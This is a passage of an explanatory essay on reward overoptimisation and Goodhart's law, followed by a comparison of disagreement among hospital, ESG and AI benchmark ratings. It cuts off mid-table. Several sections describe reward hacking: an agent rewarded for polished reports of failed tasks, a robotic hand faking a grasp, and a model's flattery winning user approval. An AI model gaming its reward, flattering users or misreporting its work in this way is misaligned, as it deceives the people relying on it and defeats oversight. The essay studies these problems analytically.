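Here *a* describes the early gain and *b* how quickly the gain wears off. The starting model scores zero. The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, it looks like this:

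| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing the best of ten answers already brings 83 per cent of the possible gain. The gain's return to zero is an extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues tested at most 60,000 answers. But they had chosen the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of the larger test.

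For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), with different values of *a* and *b*. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across methods.

Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because it only makes the gain smaller than the proxy suggests, as with the best of a thousand agents. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

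In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that symptoms alone cannot identify which of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms is at work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length does not seem to be the whole explanation.

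### Better reward models and more labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models led to higher gold scores that declined more slowly. Using four times as many labels also helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times made no difference. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger language models did not exploit the reward model more. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

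Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked more closely at the number of labels. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the gain was roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

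In the simplified theory, the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about the rest, so the most any method can do is find the best of those 2*M*. The expected value of that answer grows very slowly with *M*. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but raises the ceiling on the gain by only 41 per cent. The formula levels off at that ceiling, so it describes how much optimisation can achieve but doesn't explain why the gold score may later fall.

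The gold judge in both experiments is itself a reward model, which is an important limitation. Gao and colleagues point out that its errors may resemble the proxy's, which would make the proxy look safer than it is. They also acknowledge that human labellers sometimes choose answers that only appear to give them what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. If the gold model had made the same kind of mistake as those human judges, its score would have risen along with the proxy's. Users approved of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew for flattery, so their approval was also a poor guide to whether the model had improved.

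### Why two different rewards conflict somewhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is rarely possible to find a proxy that is simpler than the target but never works against it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a stochastic policy can choose at random. They call two reward functions *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected score on one and lower it on the other. They prove that, in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, two reward functions are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

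A change to a policy can raise its score on one reward function and lower it on another, even when the two functions are very similar. A policy's expected reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each situation, with less weight on later steps. If these frequencies are the coordinates of a point, expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward function has a direction in which its score rises fastest. Let *u* and *v* be arrows of length 1 in these directions for two reward functions, with an angle θ between them. A small move in the direction *u* − *v* changes the first score in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the second in proportion to cos θ − 1, so the first rises and the second falls whenever θ is above zero. Such a move is always possible from a policy that takes every action at least occasionally, because there are other policies in every direction around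 it.

A high Baker's cosine limits the damage from a conflict between the two scores but doesn't rule one out. With a cosine of 0.99, a step of length 1 in the worst direction raises one score and lowers the other by 0.07 each. A step of the same length in the direction that raises the first score fastest raises the first by 1 and the second by 0.99.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this omission is harmless, because switching to a plan with a higher proxy score gains at least one point from those two rooms and loses at most one from the kitchen. But if the robot can act at random, it could clean the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 0.9. That plan scores 0.9 on the proxy and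 1.9 for the owner, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. The plan with the higher proxy score is therefore worse for the owner.

Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies makes harmless proxies possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, there is a different, non-constant reward that never conflicts with the original. The evaluator still has to find that reward. A proxy that counted only the attic, for example, would score a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because those policies can still be changed slightly in every direction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for only two policies, the best one under its repaired reward and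 a reference policy. That guarantee can rule out an increase in proxy score that leaves the system worse than the reference, but it does not cover other policies.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that a conflict between the proxy and the target exists, but not that training will lead an agent to it. The theorem also counts harmless conflicts, such as a dishwashing robot that could score badly because it solved climate change instead of washing dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. The theorem is a good reason not to call a proxy safe just because it correlates with the target, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect.

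### What the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the reward covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the more there is of an attribute, the more of the shared resources it takes to add to it. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. If the site starts with low revenue and engagement, optimising the proxy could take it through these states:

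| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide at first, because putting a small amount of the shared resources into revenue adds seven times as much value as putting it into diversity. Midway, all four attributes are equally worth improving, and from then on every gain on the proxy lowers overall value. The designers could see overall value rise for a long time and wrongly conclude that their proxy was safe.

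The loss in this example stops at 14.1 because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if those attributes could fall without limit, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute would eventually push the overall value below any level. The result requires that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad overall, which is plausible if people value each further gain less, or if each gain takes more resources than the last. It also requires the optimiser to keep going until the proxy reaches its limit.

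The result is least convincing for attributes that do not compete. Developers may be able to make a chatbot more accurate without making it less polite, at least until they run out of easy improvements. The model also does not predict how soon the harm begins.

### When large errors are common

A reward model can also cover everything people care about but make mistakes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising against such a model depends on how common very large errors are. For most of its results, the paper assumes that the error is independent of the goal.

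A simpler case shows why the size of the errors matters. Let half of all answers be good, with a true value of 1, and half bad, with a value of 0. An answer with a proxy score of 10 is then either a good answer with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The chance that it is good depends on how much rarer the larger error is:

| How large errors become rarer | Good at a score of 2 | Good at a score of 10 | Good at a score of 100 |
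|---|---|---|---|
| Faster and faster (normal distribution) | 82% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| By the same factor for each extra point (exponential) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| By the same factor for each doubling (power law) | 97% | 63% | 51% |

These figures use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the smallest error is 1 and errors become 32 times rarer whenever their size doubles. Further optimisation keeps helping with normal errors but stops helping with exponential ones. With power-law errors it does harm, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, and the highest scorers are little better than answers picked at random.

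El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for goals that can take any value in a range. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when more optimisation is useless and a strong one when it is harmful. But if the goal has more extreme values than the error, the top scores mostly belong to excellent answers, and the measure works very well. For power-law errors, they suggest that even a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal may not justify selecting more narrowly than about the top half. This is only a rough warning, since in one of their examples, where both the goal and the error follow power laws, the harm begins only at about the top one in 4 million.

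*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence, and in one of its cases performance on the goal falls faster when large errors are rarer. An evaluator therefore needs to know which answers the errors affect as well as how large the errors get.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the same idea to training that penalises KL divergence. If large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. If errors are heavy-tailed, as under a power law, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model.

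Such a policy can closely resemble the starting model. Suppose it behaves as before 99.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives an answer whose error is above 10,000. This adds more than 10 points to the average reward. Under the power law in the table, the starting model gives such answers with a probability of 10,000⁻⁴, and the KL divergence is only about 0.03. With exponential errors, the same change would require a divergence of about 10, and even a mild penalty would make it less attractive.

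Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails. Gold scores could still fall, as Gao and colleagues observed, because even modest errors can favour the wrong answers. If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, optimisation can keep making them longer.

### AI judges as rewards

Developers can also replace human comparisons in training with verdicts from a language model, which is given a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. But AI judges tend to favour long, fluent and confident answers, so they may reward an agent for writing a polished confirmation of a flight it failed to book.

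In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) compared a judge that used a rubric with an independent check. Their agents worked on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program inspects the final database to see whether the agent succeeded. They repeatedly rewrote a rubric to make the judge agree with known outcomes, then tested it on new tasks. The judge passed 17.3 per cent of failed attempts with a generic rubric and 11.5 per cent with the new one. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as roughly half as many. The percentages imply 9 and 6 wrong passes out of 52 failures, a difference of three attempts that could easily be due to chance.

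Quinn and colleagues did not train an agent on either judge's verdicts, and such training could greatly increase a low error rate. For instance, the generic judge's 9 wrong passes might include 8 of 10 polished failures and only 1 of 42 plain ones. Training an agent on this judge's verdicts would then reward it for polishing its reports. If all the agent's failures became polished, the judge would pass 80 per cent of them instead of 17 per cent, even though the judge's standards had not changed.

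A better test would be to train two copies of the same agent, one on the AI judge's verdicts and the other on the program's, and have the program score both. If the judge rated the first copy highly but the program scored it poorly, the judge would be a poor reward. Singh and colleagues came close to this test with an experiment in which training on Chatbot Arena data raised a model's win rate but not its knowledge score. However, they used the AI judge only to score the finished models, not as the reward.

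### What the usual remedies can do

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising early. In the best-of-n example, a developer who stopped at 10 answers would get most of the gain at little risk. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance where optimisation turns harmful. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for different reward models, but only because they had gold scores to fit their curves. A developer without a gold model can ask people to judge new answers at intervals and stop when they no longer improve. This works well if the peak is as flat as in the example, where going from 148 to 1,000 answers lowers the true score by only 0.05 points. It is riskier if the true score drops suddenly, as it did in some earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues describe.

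A KL penalty reduces a model's reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, regardless of the penalty's size, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The penalty also let the proxy score rise higher at a given distance without any measurable gain in the gold score, so a developer who looked only at the proxy might mistake the increase for progress.

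Another option is an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Averaging reduces the errors that the models make independently, but not the ones they share, and reward models that learn from the same labellers are likely to share those labellers' mistakes. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and half of that is shared, averaging four models reduces the variance to 0.625, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5.

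Collecting new labels during training addresses the problem more directly, because people then judge the kinds of answers the model has begun to give. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 in Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, a single round of training to a distance of 4 goes past the peak and ends with a gold score of 1.23. Two rounds of distance 2, with a new reward model for the second, end at 2.61. This calculation assumes that the new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

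Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion about omitted attributes. In their model, designers can keep improving the overall value if they regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the designers can react. The designers also need to know which attributes they left out, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

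### One stopping point for two evaluators

These remedies assume there is one true score to protect. Two evaluators who want different things may disagree about when to stop, even if both can measure their own targets perfectly. Suppose both evaluators' scores follow the curve in the best-of-n table with *a* = 1, but *b* is 0.25 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first score peaks at 148 answers and the second at about 6.

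More optimisation raises both evaluators' scores up to 6 answers and lowers both beyond 148. Between 6 and 148 answers, the first evaluator's score rises from 0.74 to 1.00 while the second's falls from 0.50 to 0. A KL penalty can hold the model at any point in this range, but someone has to choose the point.

More labels from the first evaluator would help the reward model predict what that evaluator wants, but would not help the developer decide how much a loss to the second should count. If the developer trains on labels from both, the reward model's scores will tend to match the preferences of whoever supplied more labels, even if nobody meant to give that evaluator more weight.

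## Ratings that combine many measures for hospitals, companies and AI models

Any single measure can be noisy, narrow or easy to game, so evaluators often combine several into one rating. This can cancel random errors and reduce what agents gain by gaming any one measure. But evaluators still have to decide what to include, how to measure it and how much each part should count, and those who choose differently often disagree about which hospital, company or model is best.

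### Four ratings of American hospitals

In 2015 J. Matthew Austin and colleagues compared four national ratings of US hospitals, from the media company U.S. News & World Report, the health-data company Healthgrades, the employer-backed non-profit Leapfrog Group and the magazine Consumer Reports. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one rater counted as high performers, only 10 per cent were high performers on another rating, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *National Hospital Rating Systems Disagree on Best and Worst Hospitals* (2015). NEJM Clinician reports that 85 hospitals did well on two ratings, 3 on three and none on all four.

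These figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. The Hospitalist reports that only 83 hospitals had a rating from all four organisations. If each organisation had independently put a fifth of those hospitals in its top group, the expected number in all four top groups would be 83 × 0.2⁴, or 0.13. Even if the organisations agreed modestly, there could easily be no hospital in all four.

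The raters also gave high ratings to very different numbers of hospitals. Healthgrades listed 100, while Leapfrog rated a comparatively large group highly. If one rater lists 700 hospitals and another lists 100, at most 14 per cent of the 700 can be on both lists, however closely the raters agree.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from different aims. U.S. News looked for the best centres for the most difficult patients, while Healthgrades rated general quality over time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Are Consumer-Directed Hospital Ratings Systems Confusing the Public—and Even Providers?* (2015). Leapfrog and Consumer Reports both rated safety but defined it differently. U.S. News tended to favour major teaching hospitals, and Consumer Reports tended to favour small hospitals. Evan Marks of Healthgrades, quoted in Word & Brown's *Hospital Rating Systems Differ on Best and Worst*,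 saw no reason to expect overlap and compared the situation to car-safety rankings and the ratings in a magazine for car enthusiasts.

Someone with a rare tumour could sensibly follow the U.S. News ratings, while someone who needs a routine operation and fears an infection could follow Leapfrog's.

### Different grades for the same outcome

Hospital raters disagree even when they rate the same outcome, and different aims cannot explain that disagreement. In *Hospital Rating Organizations’ Quality and Patient Safety Scores*, Badr, Nahle and colleagues (2024) compared ratings of 2,384 hospitals, including U.S. News and Healthgrades ratings of 30-day survival for particular conditions. For heart failure, the two gave different ratings to 51 per cent of hospitals. For bypass surgery, they differed on 36 per cent, and on 21 per cent they differed by at least two steps on a five-step scale.

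Austin's team found that raters disagreed about whether surgeons had left objects inside patients. Leapfrog recorded such events at 198 hospitals and Healthgrades at 444, but only 164 hospitals were on both lists. The raters may have covered different periods or patients, which would explain some of the disagreement even if neither made a mistake. Differences in risk adjustment, which also affect surgeons' report cards, can change a hospital's rating too. The team cited a finding that 43 per cent of hospitals with below-average mortality under one method of adjustment had above-average mortality under another.

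Badr and colleagues also compared Leapfrog's overall grades with the stars awarded by Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans. The two differed for 70 per cent of hospitals, and by two or more steps for 25 per cent. If the ratings had been unrelated, but each rater had given out the same number of each grade, those figures would have been about 76 and 35 per cent. Agreement was poor by that standard, though the grades had a rank correlation of 0.37. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because Leapfrog gave its top grade to 688 hospitals and Medicare to only 333. The closest possible match would still have left 23 per cent of hospitals with different grades.

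### Hospital lists in 2026

Similarly, a newer comparison, Becker's Hospital Review's *9 takeaways from 3,700+ ranked hospitals* (2026), found that only three hospitals appeared on all four of these lists: U.S. News's best regional hospitals, Medicare's five-star hospitals, Forbes magazine's five-star hospitals, and the honour roll of the Lown Institute, a health-policy think tank.

Forbes and Medicare agreed most, with 120 five-star hospitals in common, or 23 per cent of the hospitals that received five stars from at least one of them. Forbes uses Medicare's data, but it compares hospitals with others of similar size and adjusts for patients' social circumstances. It also leaves out veterans' hospitals, which account for 50 of Medicare's 384 five-star hospitals.

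Forbes and Lown agreed least, with 16 hospitals in common, about the number expected if both had picked at random from the 2,598 hospitals that Forbes scored (259 × 160 / 2,598). Lown's honourees average 3.70 Medicare stars, close to the 3.81 of U.S. News's regional winners and well above the national average of 3.16, so poor care at those hospitals doesn't explain the low overlap. Lown gives 40 per cent of its score to equity, which includes charity care, community investment and the pay gap between chief executives and hourly staff. A hospital where patients are safe can therefore miss Lown's list because it provides little charity care.

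Leapfrog's treatment of missing information is harder to justify by pointing to different aims. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that Leapfrog had deliberately given artificially low scores to five Florida hospitals that declined its survey. Leapfrog then left 450 hospitals ungraded in its spring results. Giving low scores to hospitals that don't respond may encourage them to answer the survey, but patients learn little about safety from those scores.

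### Six ratings of the same companies

Investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to judge how companies treat the environment, their workers and society, and how well they are run. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, studied six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. For the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014, the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental ratings, 0.42 for social ones and 0.30 for governance.

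By contrast, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. Berg and colleagues calculated this from an older study's data by converting the letter grades to whole numbers. Creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability that a borrower will default, and financial reporting standards have had a century to converge. ESG performance depends on values that people dispute, and many companies can choose what to disclose about it.

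Suppose a company scores 1.5 standard deviations above average with one rater. If ratings are normally distributed and the correlation between two raters is 0.54, the company's expected score with the second rater is 0.81 standard deviations above average, and there is about a one in six chance that the second rater scores it below average. With a correlation of 0.99, that chance would be practically zero.

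### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement:

- **Scope.** One rater includes something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- **Measurement.** Two raters assess the same thing differently. For example, one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases.
- **Weight.** Two raters include the same things but give them different importance.

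The raters used 709 indicators, arranged in incompatible ways, so Berg and colleagues sorted them into 64 shared categories, such as water, product safety and taxes. They averaged each rater's indicators within each category, then used regression to find the category weights that best reproduced that rater's overall ratings. This simple method explained 79 to 99 per cent of the variation, depending on the rater.

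Suppose Rater A gives a company 1 for labour practices, 0 for water and 1 for lobbying, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The company's rating is 0.8. Rater B gives it 0 for both labour practices and water and doesn't cover lobbying, so its rating is 0. Lobbying contributes 0.2 to the gap, which is the scope part. The measurement part is calculated by applying the same weights to both raters' scores in the shared categories, with the weights estimated from the two sets of ratings together. If the common weight for labour practices is 0.5, the one-point difference in that category contributes 0.5. The remaining 0.1 is the weight part, because Rater A gives labour practices a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

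Across all the companies, each part's share is its covariance with the total gap, divided by the variance of the total gap. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, although one can be negative if it tends to offset another. The averages for selected pairs of raters are:

| | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| The ten pairs without MSCI | 23% | 67% | 10% |
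| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |

KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably use similar data, so it makes sense that they differ mainly in scope. MSCI also scores how relevant each issue is to a particular company. Berg and colleagues say these scores work much like company-specific weights, but the method counts them as scope because no other rater has them. The 6 per cent may therefore understate how much the raters disagree about importance.

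Weights also accounted for a small share in other tests, but it is less certain that measurement matters more than scope. Measurement's share rose to 60 per cent with an alternative set of 26 broader categories, but scope mattered as much as measurement when a different statistical method was used.

### How much of the disagreement is about aims

Berg and colleagues consider different opinions on scope and weight reasonable, but call measurement divergence problematic if ratings should rest on objective observations. This comes close to treating scope and weight as honest differences of aim and measurement as error, which would make 44 per cent of the disagreement legitimate.

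How much of the disagreement counts as measurement rather than scope depends on how broad the categories are. A rater who judges labour practices by court cases may care about legal risk, while one who looks at turnover may care about whether people like working there. The method counts their disagreement as measurement because both indicators are in the same category. If court cases and turnover had separate categories, it would count as scope. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have been about scope.

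Some of the measurement gap must nevertheless come from errors or outdated information, because the raters disagree about plain facts. It should be easy to check in public records whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board, yet the correlation between raters on this is only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate pledge, it is 0.92. Both correlations would be 1 if the raters' data were accurate and up to date.

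An investor can find out why two raters disagree about a company by asking each for the indicators behind its rating. If both recorded the same number of court cases but interpreted it differently, they disagree about what matters. If they recorded different numbers for the same period, at least one is wrong.

### The rater effect

A rater that scores a company well in one category also tends to score it well in others. Berg and colleagues call this the *rater effect*, known in psychology as the halo effect. They found that the company being scored explained, on its own, 22 per cent of the variation in category scores. Adding each rater's general opinion of each company raised this to 38 per cent. When they also accounted for companies being better in some categories than in others, the raters' general opinions still added 15 percentage points.

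Part of that increase would appear even without a real effect, because adding many terms to a regression fits some noise. With 924 companies, six raters and the ten categories that all six cover, noise alone would add roughly 5 to 7 points if the published figures don't correct for it. The true effect may therefore be closer to 10 points than 15, which is still substantial.

Berg and colleagues did not establish what causes the rater effect. Analysts may specialise in companies, so an analyst who admires a firm's climate policy also thinks well of its labour practices. Some raters also never give a good score on a question the company has not answered, whatever it does in practice, much as Leapfrog did with the Florida hospitals. A company that ignores a whole questionnaire would then score badly in many unrelated categories. Raters could test the first explanation by having some analysts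 assess a single category across many companies. If the rater effect shrank, the analysts' overall opinions of companies were probably responsible.

The rater effect also means that a rating with dozens of categories may contain much less information than it seems to. A tenth of S&P Global's categories explained 75 per cent of the variation in its overall rating.

### When weights decide the winner

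Weights contribute little to the average disagreement between ESG raters, but they can still decide a close contest. Suppose an evaluator tests two AI models on coding, mathematics and factual accuracy:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Facts | Equal weights | Weights of 50, 30 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 66 |
| Model Y | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61.7 | 61.5 |

Model Y wins with equal weights, but Model X wins for an evaluator who cares mostly about coding. If *c* is the weight on coding and *m* the weight on mathematics, with the rest on facts, X wins whenever 8*c* + 3*m* is greater than 4, which covers 40 per cent of all possible weightings. Both results can arise without any error or gaming, and testing the models again would not settle which is better.

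In *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of 2,700 hospitals using 100,000 sets of random weights for the 45 measures behind Medicare's star ratings. They found that 47.7 per cent of the hospitals reached the top tenth in at least one run, but only 9.0 per cent did so in at least half of the runs.

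A single success in 100,000 attempts was enough to count towards the 47.7 per cent, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Medicare's five-star hospitals averaged the 89th percentile across the simulations, three-star hospitals the 45th and one-star hospitals the 10th. Changing the weights often changes which good hospital ranks first, but it seldom gives a poor hospital a high rank.

Pollock and colleagues call the 9.0 per cent "reliably excellent" and say they are likely to reach the top tenth whatever the weights. That claim is too strong, because a hospital could qualify while missing the top tenth in nearly half of the runs. The status also changes over time. Of the 244 hospitals that qualified on the 2024 data, only 143 also qualified on the 2023 data.

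### Dominance

A Model V with scores of 80, 65 and 60 would dominate both X and Y, since neither scores higher on any measure. No set of weights could place it below either of them, so evaluators with quite different priorities could agree to choose it.

One agent is less likely to dominate another as the number of measures grows. If two agents' scores are unrelated across measures, the chance that one dominates the other is 25 per cent with three measures and 0.4 per cent with nine. The chance is higher when the measures are correlated, as AI benchmarks usually are. Among the 2,700 hospitals, the best were in the top tenth on no more than 20 of the 45 measures.

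An evaluator can sometimes reject an agent that no other agent dominates. Model W, with scores of 69, 61 and 49, beats X on mathematics and facts, and beats Y on coding. But X's and Y's scores average 70, 62.5 and 50, all higher than W's. W's weighted total is therefore below the average of X's and Y's totals whatever the weights, so at least one of X and Y must beat it. An evaluator who has not settled on weights can drop W and choose between X and Y.

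These comparisons cover only the measures in the table. Model V might be slow, expensive or dishonest, and an evaluator who cares about any of those would need to add a column.

### AI indices in late 2026

AI indices combine the results of many benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* and slope *s* for each benchmark:

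expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. This lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks, so a model that scores 50 per cent on a hard benchmark can rank above one that scores 80 per cent on an easy benchmark.

Nobody directly chooses the weights in Epoch AI's index, but its benchmarks still have unequal influence. A benchmark whose scores rise steeply with estimated capability counts for more than one whose scores are only weakly related to it. The index therefore tends to measure what its benchmarks have in common. This is useful for tracking general progress, but a benchmark that measures something different and important may have little effect. In a hospital index built the same way, Lown's equity scores might hardly count.

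Different models led different rankings in the autumn of 2026:

| Ranking | Date | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | September | GPT-6 Astra (167) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 29 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
| AA-Omniscience, share of right answers | October | Claude Fable 5.1 (68%) |
| AA-Omniscience, with wrong answers penalised | October | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) |
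| Arena, general ranking by users' votes | November | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) |

The table exaggerates the disagreement because the dates differ. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the score of 167, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, after Astra. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) reports that on 7 September Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on that index, at 53. Astra's standing on the two indices was then largely the same.

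The choice of measures still affects the ratings. Artificial Analysis's index includes a hallucination measure, without which a model would get no credit for declining to answer. Neither of the two indices includes the votes of ordinary users.

Giving measures equal weight also does not guarantee them equal influence. Once nearly every leading model scores close to 100 per cent on a benchmark, that benchmark has almost no effect on their order. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzles, verified scores of 98 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of a small game by playing it, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37 per cent in March 2026 and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. In an equally weighted average of the two tests, Claude's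 lead of almost 30 points on the second would far outweigh Gemini's half-point lead on the first.

### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, both from the day in September 2026 when OpenAI began to release it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7 per cent with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that passes information between the model and the game. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The Provider Adapter harness includes features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

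Differences in scope or weight cannot explain the 37-point gap, because the benchmark and the model are the same. In Berg and colleagues' terms, the whole gap is measurement divergence. It is larger than the 32.5-point gap between Astra's lower score and Claude Opus 5's score.

Both scores could be right. ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure, which suits an evaluator who wants to compare models. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software may learn more from 99.9 per cent, if the software helps as much with the customer's work as it does with these games. But comparing that score with a rival's score on the Standard harness would be unfair. Testing every leading model with its own developer's adapter would show how much of Astra's advantage comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

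The choice of harness can matter even in an index of many tests. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of nine equally weighted benchmarks, changing the harness would move Astra's total by 37.2/9, or about 4 points. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5's score at the end of September differed by only 5 points from Astra's score earlier that month.

### Whether the benchmarks measure what they claim

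An index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Many were meant to measure qualities with vague or contested definitions, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell a real difference from noise.

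A single test may measure two skills at once. If a benchmark asks for the answer to a logic puzzle in a complicated format, a model may solve the puzzle and still fail because of the format. An average of several such benchmarks would partly measure formatting, and adding more of them would not remove the error, because it is the same each time. The evaluator could rescore the answers with looser format rules, and a sharp rise in the model's score would show that reasoning was not its main problem.

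The review is a good reason to be careful with claims about broad abilities. It is weaker evidence against any particular index, because many of the 445 benchmarks have little influence, and the ones an index uses may be better or worse than average. But even SWE-bench Verified, which was among the most influential coding benchmarks, had tests that rejected some correct solutions.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

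Some evaluators avoid averaging scores and merge rankings instead. They can treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no method of turning voters' rankings into one overall ranking can always meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
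- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking at all. If one test ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and another C, A, B, then A beats B on two tests, B beats C on two and C beats A on two. Average ranks avoid this cycle, but they break the condition about A and B. Suppose three tests put A ahead of B and two put B ahead of A. The average rank is 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so A wins. Then the evaluator adds Model C:

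| | Three tests | Two tests | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
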